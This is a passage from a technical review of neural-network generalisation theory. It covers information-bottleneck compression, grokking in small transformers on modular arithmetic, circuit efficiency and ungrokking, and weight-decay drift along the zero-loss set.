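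In the full 2017 network, with slight noise, the fifth hidden layer did the same on a larger scale. Its information rose until about epoch 28 as the representations spread out. From about epoch 80, representations of the same class gathered into clusters and the information fell. Later, the saturating neurons pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the available space, and the information fell further.

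Goldfeld and colleagues then tried to prevent the clusters from forming by retraining the network with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of unit length. The penalty stopped most neurons from saturating, no clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. The retrained network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. Its test loss did not rise, whereas the compressing network's test loss started to rise at around epoch 3,200, while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing.

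This is better evidence than a correlation, because Goldfeld and colleagues intervened on the clustering. But the penalty also constrains the weights in other ways, any of which may have improved generalisation. The researchers conclude only that compression and generalisation may not be causally related. The experiment does show that this network could generalise without compressing.

Two further networks show that clustering does not depend on saturation and does not always reduce the measured information. A linear network, which cannot saturate, formed clusters and compressed, although it reached only 89% accuracy. A tanh network with stronger noise formed clusters but hardly compressed, because the noise had made neighbouring examples hard to tell apart before the clusters tightened.

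The binned measure rose and fell with the true information in these noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues inferred that the earlier studies of ordinary networks had been tracking clustering. Clustered representations occupy fewer bins than spread-out ones.

Even as a measure of clustering, binning works poorly in large layers. In an ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST, almost all of the 10,000 images had their own combination of bins, even with only two bins per neuron. The distances between representations, however, showed that after a single epoch, examples of the same class were clearly closer together in the last two layers than examples of different classes. Much of the clustering in that network therefore happened early, which does not fit a separate compression phase.

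### Tight clusters can hold a lot of information

If a fall in input information reflects clustering, one might expect finished networks with little input information to have tight clusters. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested this in June 2026 on about 500 trained models, covering eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. They measured clustering by

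$$\mathrm{NC}=\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes, $\mu_i$ is the mean representation of class $i$ and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is its within-class variance. Two classes with variance 1 and means 4 apart score 0.0625. Lower scores mean tighter clusters relative to the distance between them.

One group of models added noise to the representation and learned how much to add for each input. The training objective penalised both classification errors and information about the input beyond what the label requires. Adilova and colleagues varied the balance between these two penalties. A second group multiplied activations by random noise of fixed strength. For this group, the researchers added a loss term that encouraged tight clusters in some runs and discouraged them in others.

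Within each setup, the models' ranks by clustering score and by input information were negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on the test data in the first setup, and −0.46 on the training data in the second. A low score means tight clusters, so models with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested.

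The formula from Shwartz-Ziv's diffusion argument shows how this can happen, because the information depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the spread of a class's examples along one direction, and the noise is what the network adds. If the variance of both falls by a factor of 100, the cluster becomes tighter but carries just as much information about the input. Raising only the noise loosens the cluster and reduces the information. Adilova and colleagues make the same point with a toy model.

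Adilova and colleagues' result is compatible with the experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues, who followed individual networks through training with the noise held fixed, so that tighter clusters generally meant less information. Adilova and colleagues compared finished networks, and in their first group the amount of noise differed between networks. Putting more weight on classification produced tighter clusters and higher accuracy, but also more information about the input.

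The relation also varied between sets of models. Adilova and colleagues highlight three sets from the second group, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. They suggest that how well a model generalises may influence both its clustering and its input information, but leave this for future work. The three sets also differ in architecture and dataset, so comparing them cannot show whether generalisation is the cause. The mutual information estimates are uncertain too, because in high dimensions they can depend heavily on the estimator.

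The 2017 plots reflected a real change in those tanh networks, as examples of the same class moved closer together. Similar clustering occurs in some other networks, but the evidence does not support a general law that training first adds information about the input and then removes it. Measuring the clustering is therefore more useful for studying grokking than measuring the information.

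## The discovery of grokking and the stages found inside a small transformer

The networks in the 2017 dispute mostly learned to fit their training data and to generalise at the same time, so changes after fitting could account for little of their generalisation. In grokking, generalisation comes thousands of steps after fitting. Grokking also occurs in networks small enough for researchers to work out what the weights compute, so they can study the steps in between without estimating mutual information.

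### A delay of almost a million steps

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in missing entries in the tables of twelve operations. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97, and three combined rearrangements of five objects. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed close to chance until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect. The test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which would normally be a reason to stop training.

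The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On one of the rearrangement tasks, with 25% to 30% of the table as training data, each percentage point less data made networks take 40% to 50% longer to reach 99% test accuracy. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes them take five to eight times as long. With less data, fitting the training data still took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, became faster. More data did not always help, since networks failed to learn $x^3+xy^2+y$ within 100,000 steps even from 95% of the table.

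The delay also varies with the random starting weights. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports delays of 20,000 to 64,000 steps for five transformers that learned modular multiplication under the same settings.

Weight decay reduced the amount of data that networks needed to generalise more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried, cutting it by more than half compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less, so small weights seem to be only part of the explanation. The run with the million-step delay used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. Any theory that relies on weight decay therefore needs another explanation for this original example.

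### How structured embeddings fill in the blanks

A transformer first turns each symbol into a list of adjustable numbers, called its embedding. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) showed how the arrangement of these embeddings can let a network correctly answer sums it has not seen. Its toy network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives an input it has already learned to map to 14, so it also answers 14 for 5 + 9.

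Fitting the training data can force the embeddings into such an arrangement. In ordinary addition, for example, the training data might include both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. If the decoder never gives the same answer for two different points, the embeddings of 0 and 2 must add up to twice the embedding of 1, so the three numbers are evenly spaced along a line. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 then fix the position of 3. With enough such pairs, every number's position on the line is fixed and the network can do every sum.

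For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the training data are likely to determine the whole line once they include about 40% of the sums. Their trained networks showed a threshold at about the same point. Above it, the theory predicts that the line forms faster with more data, which agrees with the delays that Power and colleagues measured. The assumption about the decoder is strong, though, because a flexible decoder can give the same answer for many different points.

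Liu and colleagues also varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and sorted the results into four regimes:

| Regime | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | n/a |
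| Confusion | No | No | n/a |

Liu and colleagues found grokking at training settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation, and they regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, they removed the delay in generalisation with heavy dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The network then generalised in under 1,000 steps.

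Without that remedy, the transformer's embeddings had no visible structure while it was memorising, and formed a circle when it generalised. Liu and colleagues tracked how many dimensions the embeddings effectively occupied, using a measure similar to effective rank but based on variances. This number rose until the network generalised and then fell sharply, so by this measure the network grew more complex throughout the delay.

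### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the entire calculation that a one-layer transformer used to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay and full-batch updates.

The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $ka/113$ of a full turn. Adding two angles then adds the numbers, and whole turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. Take the sum 100 + 30, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113, and follow it at frequency 14:

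1. The embedding turns 100 into an angle of 140.2° and 30 into 258.1°, after dropping whole turns. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for the first number and −0.207 and −0.978 for the second.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. For the cosine, it uses the identity $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$, which gives 0.159 + 0.627 = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, the combined angle without its whole turn.
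3. The output layer compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match. The answer 17 also has an angle of 38.2°, so it scores 1.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers have almost the same angle. The answer 9 is at 41.4° and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weight on each, the totals for three candidates are:

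| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The totals act as logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the real network's logits. To test the explanation, they removed the five key frequencies from the output, which made the network worse than guessing. Removing everything else instead reduced its loss by 70%. Four more networks with different starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

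*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) later found the same rotation method in a transformer that had learned multiplication modulo 113. That network first converts each number into a kind of logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found networks of other designs that perform modular addition by a second geometric procedure, including some that run several imperfect copies of it side by side. The rotation method is therefore one of several generalising solutions, and measures built on it apply only to networks that use it.

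### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Researchers call a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job a circuit. Once they knew what the finished rotation circuit looked like, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They wrote the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, then calculated two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves that the rotation circuit produces at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It is low if the circuit can do the task on its own.
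- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else and measures the loss on the training data. A memorising solution spreads over many frequencies and hardly suffers from the removal, so a high excluded loss means that the network now depends on the rotation circuit even for examples it had memorised.

These measures divide the training run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
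|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses hardly changed while the network built the circuit that later let it generalise. The circuit was working before test accuracy rose, but the remaining memorisation outweighed its answers on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from the outputs of a network that had not yet grokked, its accuracy improved.

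This is hard to fit into a two-phase account, in which a network first learns the task and then simplifies what it has learned. After this transformer fit the training data, further training built a circuit as well as removing other components. The deletion experiment suggests that the removal caused the final jump in test accuracy, but it could do so only because the circuit was already there. Deleting the same frequencies at epoch 1,400 would have left almost nothing useful.

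The measures of simplicity also changed at different times. The sum of the squared weights fell steadily during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, while the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup. Other kinds of simplification may come even later. In replication runs by Mehendale and Chopra, rank fell a median of 750 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

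Weight decay seems to drive both the construction of the rotation circuit and the removal of the memorized solution. Without it, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Networks also grokked with dropout in place of weight decay, but not with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, perhaps because that penalty pushes a network to use few neurons and the rotation method uses many. The progress measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can be used to explain a run afterwards but not to predict when it will grok.

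He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since derived a similar sequence for simpler two-layer networks, with one stage of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. In their analysis, each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best combination of starting size and alignment outgrows the rest. This selection already happens, in a disturbed form, during memorisation, so the boundary between memorising and construction may be less sharp than the three stages suggest. Weight decay later removes the leftover noise and refines the frequencies that remain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that in two-layer networks, weight decay acts as a threshold for the frequency structure to form.

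### Why weight decay might favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the network to switch solutions when both already fit the training data. A network with perfect training accuracy can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, which makes its correct answers more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, and weight decay penalises these. Training therefore minimises

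$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one.

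This explains the switch, but the delay also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the other one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. The simulation grokked when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the delay disappeared, and when the generalising table was less efficient, it never took over. Because Varma and colleagues built these properties into the simulation, it shows that they are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks have them.

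The amount of training data should determine which circuit is more efficient. A network that has learned the rule already answers a new training example correctly, so it needs no extra weight norm, while a network that memorises must store one more answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain level of confidence requires a squared norm of 1,200 from the generalising circuit, whatever the amount of data, and 2 per training example from the memorising circuit. With 300 examples, the memorising circuit needs 600 and is more efficient. With 3,000 examples it needs 6,000, five times as much as the generalising circuit. The two are equal at 600 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

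To check the assumption about how much parameter norm each method needs, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that almost all of their output came from the rotation method. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the generalising ones. It also varied a lot with the random starting weights in both groups, and some memorising networks needed less norm than some generalising ones.

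They also tracked the two circuits through one grokking run. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the total norm fell while both circuits produced larger correct logits, so an early fall in the norm need not mean the network is removing what it memorised. These estimates are rough because the method tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's output to the rotation circuit.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

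The theory's most surprising prediction is that grokking can reverse. Suppose a network has learned the rule from 3,000 examples and then continues training on only 300 of them, few enough that memorising is now the more efficient solution. The network should then abandon the rule, even though the rule still fits all of its training data.

Varma and colleagues found this effect in one-layer transformers and named it ungrokking. They trained the networks on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The threshold was sharp and, as predicted, hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The researchers had only removed examples, unlike in the common case where a network forgets old tasks when it trains on new data.

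If the theory is right, the same pressure towards a smaller norm can produce generalisation or destroy it, depending on how much data the network has. Compression did similar harm in the 2017 networks trained on 5% of the patterns.

The second prediction concerns training sets close to the critical size, where neither circuit has much of an advantage. The network might end up with either circuit or a mixture of the two. A mixture would produce a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended in this state. Others only passed through it, including one that stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs before its norm suddenly dropped and it generalised fully. The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker than for ungrokking, because the theory allowed for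 semi-grokking without requiring it and few runs showed it.

The critical size is also less definite than the theory implies. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the outcome depends on which circuits happen to form during training. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained on addition modulo 53 did not generalise at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. This fits the theory only if the networks with the usual weight decay would have generalised eventually.

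Later studies support the general idea of a data threshold. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found one in networks with only about 12,000 weights and linked it to the critical dataset size. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes language models that learn a rule and then lose it within a single training run. The outcome depends on how often the text supports the rule and on the amount of data relative to model size. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a separate effect, which it calls anti-grokking, in which test accuracy collapses after much longer training, without the cut in data that triggers ungrokking.

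*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) points out that circuit efficiency does not explain the timing of grokking, and offers its own theory of the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to predict where grokking occurs from the measured speeds of memorising and generalising, but five cases lay beyond the predicted limit.

The most serious gap is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, as it did in the original million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Other researchers have developed theories in which the network drifts slowly among solutions that already fit the data. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue that their experiments rule out weight decay and a falling norm as the main explanations. They trained new networks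 on addition and subtraction modulo 107 with help from a network that had grokked the same operation modulo 113. The new networks generalised from 20% of the table, without weight decay and with a rising norm.

This shows that a network can learn to generalise while its norm grows. It is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, because the trained network supplied probabilities for every possible answer, and these may have contained information about the operation that ordinary labels lack. Without these probabilities, Singh and colleagues' networks did not generalise from 20% of the table within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

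Explanations based on circuits may also be too narrow. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. They suggest grokking can arise wherever a search for solutions balances error against complexity. If so, circuit efficiency would be one case of a more general mechanism.

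### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, saw a similar change of solution in individual neurons. As in Pearce and colleagues' task, three binary digits determined the answer, but the input had 40 digits instead of 30. Merrill and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples.

At intervals during training, the researchers removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. As test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at six or eight. Those neurons had looked like the others until shortly before the jump, when their weights began to grow rapidly. The weights of the other neurons slowly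 shrank.

Like the transformer, these networks built some parts while removing others. But the growth began only slightly before test accuracy jumped, whereas the transformer's rotation circuit took thousands of epochs to form. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably caused the jump, but they did not test this by blocking the growth. Their networks also used more neurons than necessary, since four are enough for this task.

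Their work also casts doubt on the label "memorising". In a separate experiment on addition, a transformer scored above chance on unseen pairs well before it grokked. Its score matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training data, as if it had memorised the training answers and learned that $a+b$ equals $b+a$. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a more direct overlap between memorisation and reasoning in models that had memorised some wrong labels in a reasoning task. Removing an intermediate result that the models used for correct reasoning also damaged recall of the wrong labels, so cleanup in such models cannot simply delete one circuit without affecting the other.

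## Why training keeps changing a network that already fits its data

Circuit efficiency suggests why weight decay might favour a generalising solution, but it does not explain how a network gets there from a memorising one. A network that fits its training data exactly can keep changing because, if it has more weights than it needs, it can usually fit the same data in infinitely many ways. The weight settings that fit the data exactly make up the zero-loss set. The loss has no slope there, so gradient descent on the loss alone would stop, but a weak force such as weight decay can move the network along the set without spoiling the fit.

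### Two weights and one training example

The smallest useful case is a network that multiplies its input first by $a$ and then by $b$. Its only training example has input 1 and output 1. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

The zero-loss set is the curve $ab=1$. One point on it is $a=4$, $b=1/4$. The points with the smallest norm are $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$.

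The theories in this section mostly treat training as gradient flow, a smooth motion down the slope that gradient descent approaches when its steps are tiny. Under gradient flow, the fitting error $e=ab-1$ and the imbalance between the weights change as follows:

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-(a^2+b^2)\,e-2\lambda ab,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2)=-2\lambda\,(a^2-b^2).$$

When $a=4$ and $b=1/4$, the sum $a^2+b^2$ is about 16, so fitting errors shrink on a time scale of about 1/16. The imbalance between the weights decays exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which gives a time scale of 50 when $\lambda=0.01$. Fitting errors therefore shrink about 800 times faster than the imbalance does.

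| Time | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a^2+b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 0.997 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 0.993 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.990 | 2.0 |

The squared norm falls by a factor of eight while the product hardly changes. Weight decay alone can only shrink weights, yet the smaller weight, $b$, grows. Weight decay keeps the product slightly below 1, and the small remaining error increases $b$. At the start, the error increases $b$ by about 0.005 per unit of time, twice the rate at which weight decay shrinks it.

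This network's output is always $ab$ times its input, so it computes almost the same function throughout the drift. In larger networks, different points on the zero-loss set usually produce different outputs on unseen inputs, so the drift can change test accuracy.

### Starting with large weights

*Omnigrok* traces the delay in grokking to a large starting weight norm. The paper fixes the norm at a series of values and minimises the training loss at each one. The plot of training loss against the norm is L-shaped, with high loss at small norms and loss close to zero from some point on. The plot of test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a critical norm $w_c$.

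A network with a large starting norm $w_0$ quickly finds a nearby solution on the flat part of the L, where test loss is still high. If only weight decay acts from then on, with strength $\gamma$, the norm shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$ and reaches the critical value after

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

For a network that starts at twice the critical norm with $\gamma=0.001$, the delay is about 690 units of time. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and so does starting at four times the critical norm instead of twice.

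One experiment trained a small network to imitate another, with starting weights twice their normal size. As predicted, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay. Larger starting weights also delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. But the molecule network was trained without weight decay, so something else must have caused its late improvement.

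The account also does not explain why networks with one particular weight norm should generalise. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying all the weights of many common networks by a positive constant only rescales the output, so these networks can represent the same classifiers at every norm.

Their own theory concerns the direction of the weights as well as their size. It covers smooth networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. The theory assumes that the starting weights are a fixed setting multiplied by a very large number $\alpha$, the initial output is zero, and weight decay is very small.

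When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a great deal. The network can therefore fit its data while keeping nearly the same direction, and it behaves like a kernel method: a linear model built on whatever features the starting weights provide. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. When this factor gets down to about 1, tiny changes in direction no longer suffice, and fitting the data requires new features. This happens at

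$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha,$$

or about 4,600 units of time for $\alpha=100$ and $\lambda=0.001$.

Lyu and colleagues proved that a classifier nearly meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin soon afterwards. The margin is the smallest lead of the right answer over the wrong one on any training example, for a given weight norm. In regression, where the network predicts numbers, the corresponding target is the smallest norm that fits the data. Meeting first-order conditions means that no small step gives a first-order improvement, but the solution may not be the best one. As $\alpha$ grows, the switch takes up a smaller share of the total waiting time, which would explain why grokking can be abrupt.

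One of their examples is another incomplete table, a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of its cells filled in. They proved that, for their model, the early solution puts zero in every unseen cell except those whose values follow from the table's symmetry. In the experiment, the model fitted the known cells in about 10 steps but took about a million to fill in the rest.

### From lazy to rich training

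Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, describe a similar change without relying on weight decay. Training is lazy when a network fits its data without changing its internal features, and rich when those features change. Large starting weights can make training lazy, but so can multiplying the network's output by a large constant, because small changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data.

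Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns to square a particular weighted sum of its inputs. At the start, its features suit linear functions much better than squares. With $D$ inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the task, while a network that learns features needs a number closer to $D$. Grokking should therefore occur when the number of training examples is between the two. With 50 examples the network failed to generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without a delay.

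Kumar and colleagues also split the test loss into parts. Early in training, the network approximated the squares with a linear function, which made its predictions on new inputs worse. Later, its weights lined up with the relevant weighted sum and the test loss fell.

The theory predicts a longer delay when the output multiplier is larger or the starting features are less suited to the task, but it gives no formula for the delay. Kumar and colleagues found support for the theory beyond the toy task when they eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by reducing the multiplier.

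A change in regularisation strength could instead explain the transformer result. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by the square of the multiplier to keep training speeds comparable. According to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), this correction is valid only for squared error and plain gradient descent. The transformer used AdamW, and common implementations of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so changing the multiplier also changed the strength of regularisation. With a constant learning rate, smaller multipliers slowed grokking instead of speeding it up.

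Kumar and colleagues found that this transformer left the lazy regime early in training but still grokked. They conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### The direction of the drift

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) derives the path a network takes after it has fitted its data. The derivation is for squared error and assumes a smooth network with enough weights to fit every training output, gradient flow, and vanishingly small weight decay. If weight decay is small enough, a network that starts on the zero-loss set, the set of weights that fit the data exactly, stays arbitrarily close to it. Near the set, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the network nearby but does not move it along the set. Weight decay moves the network along the set in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights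 fastest.

Musat illustrates this with a model that learns to add from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and starts with weights of −1 and 1. After about 10 steps, the weights are roughly 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 6 for 2 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights close to 1 and 1, and the model can add any two numbers.

A simulation of addition modulo 37 is stronger evidence that drift can produce generalisation by itself. Musat updated only the embeddings, using a formula derived from the theory, and at every step gave the second layer the smallest weights that fitted the training data. Training error was therefore exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, while the embeddings formed circles like those in ordinary grokking networks.

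The derivation also suggests why the embeddings change. Training reduces the sum of their squared norm and the squared norm of the smallest second layer that can fit the data using them. Better-organised embeddings allow a second layer with a smaller norm.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result that also covers the fast phase. As the weight decay $\lambda$ tends to zero, the network first follows the path it would take without weight decay. It begins to drift towards smaller norms at a time of order $1/\lambda$. Their proof requires that training without weight decay would converge to finite weights. This excludes classifiers trained with cross-entropy that can fit all their examples, because their weights would keep growing.

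### Leftover error as a source of new features

In the two-weight network, $b$ grew because weight decay kept a small error from reaching zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of feature learning on the same effect. It assumes squared error, gradient flow and the same scaling property as Lyu and colleagues, and adds weight decay to the loss as a penalty.

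They divide the training outputs into patterns, which in modular addition are waves of different frequencies. For each pattern, a strength $\Lambda$ measures how readily small weight changes can alter the output in that pattern. If the features stay fixed, a network with one hidden layer ends up missing a fraction of each target pattern equal to

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this is about 0.1% at a strength of 16, as in the two-weight example, but 50% at a strength of 0.02. The network's fit is therefore worst for patterns that its current features represent poorly.

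The leftover error then changes the features. Pracher and colleagues follow one pattern at a time and assume that correcting its error increases its strength, at a rate set by a positive constant $\kappa$. For a pattern of size $y$ in the target, they obtain

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}\approx 2\lambda\left(\frac{\kappa y}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the leftover error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. The factor $2\lambda$ in front slows both, so generalisation takes a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, or a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ with a learning rate of $\eta$. If weight decay is too strong, the pattern stops growing before the network can generalise. Even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training data.

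This account is compatible with Musat's. Weight decay pushes a network slightly off the zero-loss set, and the leftover error pushes it back. Together they move the network along the set, with some weights growing and others shrinking. But $\kappa$ is assumed to be positive, and the equation ignores interactions between patterns.

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, varying the learning rate $\eta$ and the strength of weight decay $\lambda$. Among the networks that grokked, the time to reach 10% test accuracy was roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The time to reach 80% accuracy followed the same relationship in a grid of 1,890 transformers, even though these lack the scaling property that the proof requires.

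Delayed generalisation with this scaling can also occur in models whose features are fixed, so the scaling does not show that the networks were learning features. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solved linear models with fixed features exactly and found a delay proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\beta$ is the momentum, the share of the previous step carried into the next.

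The formula also doesn't predict exactly when a given network will grok. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all used the same weight decay, but the slowest took more than three times as many steps to grok as the fastest. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a close fit between the delay and $1/\lambda$ within one range of settings, but at very small learning rates the delay grew faster than $1/\eta$. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), transformers trained with AdamW showed the expected exponential decline, but at about a quarter of the rate predicted for plain gradient descent. That figure comes from 39 runs selected because an exponential curve fitted them well.

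### When a smaller norm helps

The theorems show, for the models they cover, that training has two time scales and a falling norm, but not that the late solution generalises better. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge this gap and appeal to the common observation that smaller norms tend to go with better generalisation.

Weight decay can also move a model away from the right answer. Suppose the true rule in Musat's addition model were "double the second number" instead of "add". The example 1, 1 → 2 would still be correct, and the early weights of 0 and 2 would match the true rule exactly, but weight decay would then move the model away from them.

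Lyu and colleagues produced this reversal in a trained network and called it misgrokking. They used 32 training examples from two classes separated by a wide gap, which suited the early kernel solution. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Training tended to lead to a late solution that relied on few inputs, but the true rule used many. The same tendency produced grokking on a task where only three of 100,000 inputs mattered.

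A smaller norm does imply another kind of simplicity in some models. Boursier and colleagues studied a model that recovers a matrix $M$ from some of its entries by writing it as a product $UV^\top$. For any $M$, the minimum of half the summed squared weights in $U$ and $V$ equals the sum of the singular values of $M$. Reducing the norm therefore tends to reduce the sum of the singular values, which favours low-rank matrices.

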